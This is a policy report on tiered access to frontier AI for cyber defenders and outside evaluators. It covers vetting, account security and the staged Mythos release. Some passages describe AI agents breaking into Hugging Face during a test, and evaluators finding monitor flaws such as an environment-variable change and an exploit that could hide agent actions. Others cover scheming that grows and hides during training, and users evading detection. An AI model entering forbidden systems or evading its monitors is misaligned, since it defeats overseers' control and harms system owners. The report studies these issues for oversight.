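In May 2025, *Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the research organization Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed "differential access", which means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. For lower-risk capabilities, a developer would promote access by making them widely available and encouraging important defenders to adopt them. For medium-risk capabilities, it would manage access by controlling distribution and giving some defenders priority. For higher-risk capabilities, it would deny access by default but admit selected defenders, because they need time to prepare for attackers who will eventually have similar tools. The choice of approach depends on what the model can do and on each defender's role and maturity.

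A company can apply this scheme task by task. Checking one's own code for mistakes carries little risk, so anyone should be able to do it with the public model. Confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw is riskier, but thousands of verified defenders may need to do it. Attacking the control systems of a power grid, even with the owner's permission, is work for a few organizations. CVP roughly follows this pattern. Anthropic lets users review code, patch software and sort security alerts with its public models, and has three tiers for work that its filters might block.

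| CVP tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

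Red Team reviews are taking longer than their target because of high demand, but an applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Daybreak has two named tiers, Blue and Red, but in practice three levels of access. Blue is for defensive work and is open to individuals. Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and only organizations can apply, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. Every Red organization can use GPT-5.6 Cyber but needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's overview of the program gives no target for review times.

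The two companies also differ in what a higher tier gives a member. All three CVP tiers include the same models, among them Mythos 5.2, and differ only in their safeguards. In Daybreak, the models change too. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but face the same safeguards as everyone else on several others, including Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

Tests by both companies show how much the tiers differ. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its Opus 5.5 model on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, with five attempts at each. Without CVP, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times.

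That 68% success rate is practically the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards, so Red Team members have an unfiltered model for this kind of work. The tier still blocks some activities in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise Anthropic has to rely on admitting the right people and noticing if it has admitted the wrong ones.

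OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a different test, which measured how often models complete advanced requests such as bypassing a login check or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. OpenAI trained the Red model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to refuse less, and it completed 95.0%. Sol's two figures are close because Blue access removes the separate filters that screen requests but doesn't change the model's training to refuse such work.

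The 2.0% result means that a criminal who gets into Blue gains little direct help with advanced attacks, which is a good reason to make Blue easy to join. It doesn't show that Blue fails at malware analysis or code review, because the test consists of offensive tasks, which Blue is not meant for.

CVP loosens only cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic's biology filters stay on in every tier. A biomedical organization that wants Mythos 5.2 with looser biology filters therefore needs a different kind of admission. It would also need to provide different evidence, because a record of finding software flaws doesn't show how safely a laboratory handles pathogens.

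### Identity, skill and permission

An individual who applies to CVP needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and an owner or administrator applies for everyone in it. OpenAI also verifies individuals' identities and requires them to be at least 18. These checks deter people who want to stay anonymous and make it harder for someone a company has expelled to return under a new name. But a criminal can have a genuine passport, so the checks reveal little about an applicant's intentions.

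For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of skill and authorization, which depends on the type of applicant:

- **An in-house red team**, whose members attack their own employer's systems to test them, needs proof of the employer's security program, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months. It names its leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
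- **A government red team** needs the same evidence apart from the proof of a security program.
- **A testing firm** needs one recognized proof in its own name, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent CVE credit, which is public credit for finding a flaw listed in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities.
- **A smaller firm without such a proof** needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

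Anthropic prefers links that it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee admission.

This definition of a trusted user is far more useful than any in the safety frameworks, but evidence of skill doesn't separate honest experts from dishonest ones. A criminal group that can find unknown flaws could report one, collect the credit and keep the rest for itself. Requiring proof of skill mainly keeps out amateurs, so the malicious applicants who pass will tend to be capable. Evidence of authorization is closer to what the company needs to know, but an in-house team provides it largely by stating that its tests are authorized, and a dishonest applicant can say the same.

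OpenAI's criteria are less specific. It may ask about an organization's cybersecurity capabilities and planned work, and it considers identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It states no minimum for these factors, so a firm that it turns down would have to guess what to improve. By contrast, a small firm that Anthropic turns down can look at Anthropic's list and hire a second certified tester.

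### Why most rejected applicants are honest

Even accurate vetting rejects many more honest people than criminals. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a program and 1% of them are malicious. The vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants but also rejects 10% of the legitimate ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
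| Admitted | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Rejected | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |

The company correctly judges 90% of legitimate applicants and 90% of malicious ones, yet about 92% of those it rejects are legitimate (990 of 1,080). Legitimate applicants outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly rejecting 10% of them affects far more people than correctly rejecting 90% of the malicious ones. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a company should not treat rejected applicants as suspects or report them as suspects to other companies.

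The vetting still achieves a lot. Only about 0.11% of the people admitted are malicious, a ninth of the share among applicants.

Letting refused applicants try again corrects many wrongful refusals but also admits more malicious applicants. Anthropic allows a refused applicant to reapply after seven days. If all 1,080 did so, and the vetting made independent errors at the same rates, it would admit another 891 legitimate applicants and nine more malicious ones. That is one malicious applicant for every 99 legitimate ones, compared with one for every 891 in the first round. If everyone still refused applied a third time, the total number of malicious members would reach about 27.

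In practice, errors in vetting repeat applications are not independent. An honest researcher without the right certificate will be refused until she gets one, while a forger may learn from a refusal which document to improve. Anthropic sensibly advises people to reapply when something has changed or they have stronger evidence. It could also compare each new application with the previous ones and look more closely at applicants whose claims keep changing.

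No company knows what share of its applicants are malicious. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same vetting would reject 999 legitimate applicants to stop nine malicious ones. That is 111 legitimate applicants rejected for each malicious one stopped, up from 11. This might be acceptable for a tier in which members attack power grids, because a single misuser could do enormous damage, but it would be hard to justify for a tier that mostly helps people analyse malware. The required evidence should therefore increase steeply from one tier to the next, as it does in CVP.

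### Account security, seats and clients

Careful vetting does not stop someone who steals an admitted member's account. In the earlier worked example, cutting the share of stolen accounts from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the vetted program's expected incidents from 1.1 to 0.2.

For Defense Access, Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team organizations also need accounts on their own email domain, devices they control, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

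Organizations attest to most of this themselves. Anthropic's systems can check an API key's settings and keep a workspace inactive until those settings are correct, but an attestation is the only evidence the rules mention for the background checks.

OpenAI focuses on how individuals sign in. Each individual member needs at least one physical FIDO2 key, a small device that proves the owner's identity cryptographically, so a thief who tricks someone into revealing a password still can't get in. A passkey stored in software doesn't qualify. Once the required security mode is on, members can't sign in with a password or a code sent by email or text message. OpenAI announced the hardware-key rule in August and gave existing members until 1 October to comply. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently, which is a real drawback for a researcher working alone.

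Organizations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also send their requests from a network address on an allowlist, so a stolen key shouldn't work from the thief's own computer. The requests must come from a designated project in which an owner has turned on Daybreak Red, so an employee can't accidentally use looser safeguards in the organization's ordinary work.

Seat limits reduce the number of accounts that could be misused. An organization can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25, all from the team named in its application. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator of the organization counts toward the limit, and exceeding it suspends access for all the organization's workspaces until the number is back within the limit. OpenAI lets organizations restrict Daybreak to particular roles and projects, but the Daybreak overview gives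 no maximum number of users.

A vetted firm could also undo the vetting by letting its customers use the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. The risk is much lower when a customer receives only a finished product, such as a patch.

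CVP's rules for client work follow this reasoning. Membership covers only a firm's internal work, and each service for customers needs separate approval. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's own staff run the model and hand over reviewed results. It also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or read its raw output, but it does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its membership.

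OpenAI bans resale and customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak membership and refers firms that want to do either to a partner program. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that may build the models into their products and client services. A hospital that can afford one of these vendors could therefore benefit from a restricted model without applying for access itself.

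### Records, monitoring and removal

A company needs records to detect misuse. A request to test one login page looks the same whether it comes from a tester or a thief, but several weeks of requests may show a member probing systems unrelated to the stated work. Anthropic therefore requires data retention from CVP members, except that organizations with an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos can use CVP internally with no retention. This leaves Anthropic without much of the record it would need to investigate an incident involving those members. It plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage that they control, which may be a better compromise.

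Daybreak membership doesn't exempt anyone from retention either. An organization with a separate zero-retention arrangement must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber in that project.

Monitoring also has to cover the agents, because they can cause harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request calls for high-risk behaviour, and that OpenAI monitors the model itself for rule-breaking. The company also trained the model in a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, to teach it to stay out of systems the user has put off limits. In August, OpenAI began strongly encouraging Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier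 actions before they happen, but customers who keep full-access mode don't get this review.

If Anthropic sees a member's activity violating its policies, it can "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion". This clause has a trigger and an action, but it lacks the other parts of a checkable commitment: a named decision-maker, a deadline and a record.

Anthropic needs to be able to act immediately, because a thief who has taken over an account could keep using it while a hearing took place. But it could suspend the account first and hear an appeal afterwards, which CVP's rules don't provide for. The right to reapply is a poor substitute, because it is for applicants whom Anthropic didn't approve and doesn't require anyone to explain or reconsider the original decision.

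### Defenders who get too little

Many of the complaints come from people who passed the vetting or would easily pass it. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI's earlier specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals. OpenAI presents the successor model's 95.0% completion rate as its response. Anthropic warns CVP members that its filters may still block permitted work while it refines them.

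Daybreak has thousands of members, according to OpenAI figures relayed by The Vanguard USA. The objection that Blue's limits favour attackers with open-weight models applies to many of them. These members can use Astra, but only with the same safeguards as the public, and must switch to another model to get fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

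Independent researchers have the least opportunity to move to a higher tier. Neither company lets them apply for the tier that covers penetration testing and exploit development, however good their record. One reason is that an individual has no employer to run background checks or manage devices. Still, independent bug hunters often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before a software maker will take it seriously. Anthropic's Defense tier lets them validate vulnerabilities, but the blocks in the company's own test suggest that the filters could stop work that resembles a full attack.

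*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that Glasswing's first participants were mostly large American firms at the leading edge of the software industry, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run old systems with few security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped develop the idea of differential access, argue that developers have managed access without doing enough to promote it. They suggest starting with suppliers that protect many customers at once, or with organizations whose failure would do the most damage, such as water and electricity companies. A verification program could use the same two criteria to decide which applications to review first.

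Both companies have responded with subsidies. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months for groups including local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for securing open-source software and is working with security vendors to put Mythos into tools that defenders already use.

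Credits help an organization that has the staff to use them. Ee and Kraprayoon mainly argue that many organizations lack such staff. A hospital, for example, also needs people who can supervise a new tool and introduce it without interrupting care. Building the model into existing products comes closer to solving this problem, but Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that vendors have much incentive to design products for such a small and fragmented group of customers. They want governments to pay for engineers to work inside these organizations.

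### The dispute over Daybreak Blue data

A security researcher's sessions may contain a client's code or unpatched flaws. In late October 2026, OpenAI emailed Daybreak Blue members that from 29 November it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models. According to the email, quoted in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026), this would apply even to members who had turned off the setting that permits training on their data. Business and enterprise customers were exempt.

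The announcement contradicted what members had reason to expect, because individuals must turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security to join Daybreak, and doing so automatically switches off training on their data. In the email, OpenAI also withdrew individuals' API access to Blue from 20 November, as Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports. Their API keys would still work, but with the usual refusals. To keep using Blue through the API, they would have to move to a business account.

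Members were angry, partly because they feared OpenAI would use their work to train products that competed with them. OpenAI sent a second email promising a way to opt out. At the end of October, according to Infobae, the company had not explained whether it would remove unrepaired flaws from the data, how long it would keep the sessions or whether people would read them.

OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, replied to Johnson for the company in early November. He said that members could still opt out of training, and that OpenAI would use the data it collected to prevent abuse of its models, not to train on defenders' work. This answers the main complaint, and it describes a narrower use of the data than the original email, which listed better safeguards as only one of the ways OpenAI would improve its models. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI could train a misuse filter on members' sessions,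 which a company might regard as preventing abuse.

A program's rules could prevent this kind of dispute by stating that the company keeps sessions for a fixed number of days to investigate misuse, and uses them for training of any kind only if the member agrees. Researchers who can't rely on such a rule may leave the program or keep their most sensitive work out of it. Some announced on social media that they would leave.

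### Reported unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a group interested in unreleased AI models was regularly using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to Glasswing participants. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* summarizes the report, which cited documentation and a person familiar with the matter. One person involved had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work at another company. The group guessed the model's online location from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment startup, and from the format of Anthropic's earlier models.

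Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the access extended further. It did not confirm in that statement that the access had taken place.

Stricter vetting of Glasswing applicants would not have prevented the unauthorized access Bloomberg described, because the group never applied and relied on someone who already had legitimate access for a different purpose. A filter for dangerous requests would not have caught the group either. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the users stuck to simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

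To detect such a group, a company has to check who is using the model and from where, for contractors as well as customers, even when the requests are harmless. An address allowlist like the one for GPT-6 Cyber would block someone at home with a guessed location and a borrowed login, but not the same person working from inside the vendor's network.

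## Access for outside evaluators and researchers

Outside evaluators need to find out how dangerous a model is and whether the company's precautions work, and the version that vetted customers use for their work is often not enough for that. Evaluators may need an unreleased model, a version with fewer safeguards, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), the training data, or an hour with the engineers who built the monitoring system. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models and has let cybersecurity and biology specialists test models with and without safeguards.

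*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a flaw that testing through an API would probably have missed. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

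### The least access that suffices

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) argued that researchers should get the minimum access their work requires. It found that lack of access often limits safety research, but that needs differ greatly between fields. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, which allow stronger attacks and fine-tuning. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, data and documents that show how the company built and tested the model.

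Charnock and colleagues divide what an evaluator inside the company needs into infrastructure, personnel and documents. The table below combines these distinctions.

| Task | Least access that usually suffices | What an evaluator would miss with less |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a released product resists jailbreaks | An ordinary account or API | Nothing, if the company doesn't ban the account |
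| Find the most a model can do in a dangerous field | A version with the fewest safeguards, before release | Abilities that refusals hide |
| Test whether fine-tuning removes refusals | A fine-tuning API, with the weights still on the company's servers | The behaviour of the changed model |
| Look for signs of deception | Raw chain of thought | Reasoning that the final answer leaves out |
| Study how a model represents information | Its internal calculations, through a secure interface | The mechanism behind the behaviour |
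| Find out how training produced a behaviour | Checkpoints (versions saved during training), training data and rewards | Behaviour that later became invisible |
| Test the monitoring of internal agents | The live system and the staff who run it | Flaws in how the company set it up |

Evaluators may need one kind of access without needing another. Someone investigating the monitoring system, for example, may need to interview several engineers but need no access to the weights. Extra access also adds risk, and the RUSI researchers rated permission to read a model's internals as a high risk for theft. Charnock and colleagues accept that tests of a finished model before release typically need only an API, so a company has little reason to bring evaluators into its offices for those tests.

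However, an evaluator who sees only the finished model can be misled, because they can't reconstruct how its behavior changed during training. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then become hidden as the model learns to word its reasoning innocuously. They also report that OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation more often as training went on, from 2% of the time at the start of one stage to over 20% later.

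### What to promise evaluators in advance

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early but found no qualified evaluators.

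Under the Code, evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code indicates that 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. After release, signatories must also offer suitable evaluators free access for further research and publish the criteria for choosing them. Signatories normally can't delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

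Much depends on what "adequate" means, and the company is the first to interpret it. An access commitment could make the Code's terms firmer. The company would publish eligibility criteria, accept applications under them, and give reasons for refusals. The 20 days would start when evaluators receive a nearly final model and restart if the company substantially retrains it, because otherwise evaluators may test a version that nobody will use.

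The company could promise evaluators the minimum depth of access in the table for each task, and let them ask for more. Charnock and colleagues recommend that it grant these requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator the reason. This is a better default than a fixed list because evaluators often learn what they need only after they start.

Access agreements also need a clause on time and computing power. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but took six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and couldn't query the model involved. They had AI agents do much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said the agents' output was often wrong,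 overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Evaluators should be free to accept computing power without taking a fee, and the company should disclose any payment to the evaluator, any investment in it and any talks about buying it. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator joins a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the US must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, and evaluators could follow the same rule for the companies they assess.

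Evaluators need duties too, because the AISI tests described earlier reached real people on the open internet. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and sets the conditions for stopping a test.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates model behaviour; and Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting a model's internal workings.

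| Evaluator | Subject | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's training and test attempts, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
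| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the model's internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

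OpenAI chose all four organizations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must also approve the individuals from Transluce and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

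Apollo's terms are strictest about conversations with OpenAI employees. OpenAI picks whom Apollo's team may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at the company approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

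UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. An outsider can't easily tell these motives apart, so Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work matters a great deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right essential.

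That right is an improvement on the terms of a separate pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system and found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

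The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction in Transluce's agreement. If OpenAI decided a model was too dangerous to release, the public would never read what Transluce found in it. The Safety and Security Committee, which is outside management but still part of OpenAI's governance, will get the complete findings.

The agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed, although METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like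 contract work. He also points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a separate kind of audit.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It plans a longer assessment with broader access with Transluce in early 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

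### Anthropic's open-ended commitment

Amodei's September commitment was broader than OpenAI's agreements because it was to an ongoing arrangement. The work has begun, but Anthropic's safety framework has no clause covering the commitment, so it depends on the company keeping its word. Transluce, by contrast, can point to agreed dates and a procedure for disputes.

Anthropic gave outsiders this kind of access before its September promise. Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists employee-level access for Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who later investigated OpenAI. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the automated-research threshold is better evidence of independence, since it shows that an evaluator can reach a conclusion unwelcome to the company that invited it. But METR's March pilot, like OpenAI's agreements, covered only part of the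 company's systems.

### Security and the choice of examiners

Companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators see. People working on site may overhear research plans or notice designs unrelated to their assignment, and later take that knowledge to a rival. During the summer monitoring pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the evaluators, whose company-issued devices stayed in the building. Such rules can make deeper access possible, because evaluators who work only on site don't need credentials that could be stolen over the internet.

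Approving individual evaluators also has precedent. Charnock and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends to that state's nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. But the agency employs the inspectors and works under rules that apply to many countries, whereas OpenAI chose the organizations itself, negotiated a different scope with each, and decides on requests for more access.

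Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI for copyright violations, argues that an investigation on these terms isn't truly independent. That fairly describes the control OpenAI retains, but the findings can still be useful, because an evaluator that can publish refusals and explain redactions gives readers some idea of what is missing. The list of approved interviewees is harder to defend on security grounds, since every employee already works under confidentiality rules and the evaluators have passed screening. Von Arx says conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. If management chooses the interviewees, it could leave out the person who knows about a problem.

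Staff may still be cautious about talking to evaluators. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees could reasonably wonder what they may tell an evaluator. A commitment should therefore protect staff who speak to approved evaluators about safety.

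A workable compromise would let the company reject an individual evaluator for a stated security reason, but the evaluator's organization would choose the replacement and decide whom to interview. The company could redact only defined categories of secrets.

### Researchers without an agreement

All four of OpenAI's agreements concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built assessment system could protect companies more than the public and neglect the harms that most affect people. Those other harms are often studied by academics, most of whom will never work inside a frontier company.

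Outside researchers have some alternatives. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison also lists OpenAI's public fine-tuning API and the downloadable frontier models of Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Researchers can examine a downloaded model as deeply as they like, but can't assume that a closed model behaves the same way.

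An academic who tests a closed model through an ordinary account also risks losing that account. Checking whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice requires asking for it repeatedly, which the company's monitoring may flag as misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a legal safe harbor to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits by the company, and a technical one to protect them from losing their accounts.

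Signatories to the EU Code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to after release. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, avoid disrupting the service, and not deliberately misuse confidential user data or endanger public safety. A doctoral student using an ordinary subscription might not qualify, so a company should extend similar protection to people it hasn't selected.

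Criminals might pose as researchers. A company could reduce this risk by letting universities vouch for accounts before testing starts and by requiring a short description of the planned tests. If monitoring flagged such an account, a person would compare the activity with the description before closing the account. As with verified customers, the company could suspend the account first in an emergency and finish the review within, say, five working days. The model's normal safeguards would stay in place, because the researcher needs protection from losing the account over the tests, not access to a more dangerous model.

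A company that offers a safe harbor can waive only its own claims. If a researcher's agent breaks into someone else's server, the safe harbor doesn't bind that server's owner.

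## Widening and withdrawing access in stages

A company that is unsure how people will use a model can give it to a small group first and widen access as it learns more. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019 but worked out the procedure as it went. A company that plans the stages before launch has to choose the first group and decide what it needs to learn from them. It also has to write down the conditions for moving to the next stage, the conditions for withdrawing access, and how much warning it will give.

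### Planning the stages

The first group to get access should be able to act on what the model produces. For a model that finds software flaws, the best candidates are organizations that own widely used code and employ engineers who can fix it, because a flaw that has been found but not fixed may leak to attackers. The group should also be small enough for the company to read members' reports and notice unusual activity in their accounts.

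The company then needs a question to answer at each stage, or the stage will only delay the release. The plan below uses invented numbers and is for an imaginary model that is good at finding flaws.

| Who gets access | What the company needs to learn | Condition for the next stage | Condition for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 owners of widely used software | How fast they can repair what the model finds | They have repaired 70% of the serious flaws confirmed in the first 60 days | An outsider uses a partner's account |
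| 1,000 vetted security teams | Whether looser filters lead to misuse | Three months with no serious misuse | A member attacks a system without permission |
| The public, with strict filters | How often the filters fail or block harmless work | None, as this is the last stage | A jailbreak works on most prohibited requests |

Sensible numbers are hard to choose, but outsiders can use even a badly chosen one to check whether the company followed its plan. Each stage also needs a review date, because its condition may never be met. For example, if the first 50 partners repaired flaws slowly, this plan would keep everyone else waiting for a reason unrelated to misuse.

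A company should match any withdrawal of access to the problem. If someone steals an account, the company should close it and check the others. If a jailbreak works for every user, the company should tighten the filters for all of them.

### Claude Mythos from April to December 2026

The release of Claude Mythos is the best-documented recent example. It began on 7 April with *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which Anthropic gave access to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organizations that maintain critical software.

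| Date (2026) | What changed | Reason Anthropic gave | Had Anthropic announced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners got Mythos Preview | Defenders should fix flaws before such capabilities spread | First stage |
| 2 June | About 150 more organizations joined | An attack on their code could be catastrophic | Yes, on 22 May, without a number or date |
| 9 June | The public got Fable 5, and partners got Mythos 5 | The safeguards were now strong enough | Yes, with safeguards as the condition since April |
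| 21 August | Business customers could run Mythos 5 scans in Claude Security | Users who receive only finished results can't steer the model | Only the general aim of reaching more defenders |
| 6 October | Three tiers replaced Glasswing and the older verification program | Filters on public models block most security work | Yes, in June and August |
| 9 November | Vetted organizations got Mythos 5.2 | It was an upgrade | Yes, the October tiers were to include new models |
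| 30 November | Vetted US public-sector teams got Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's government cloud | Agencies have to protect critical services | Government teams could already apply in October |

In April, Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to offer models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to first test new safeguards on a less risky Opus model. It also promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45 days. The partners therefore knew roughly what Anthropic wanted to learn and what had to happen before a wider release.

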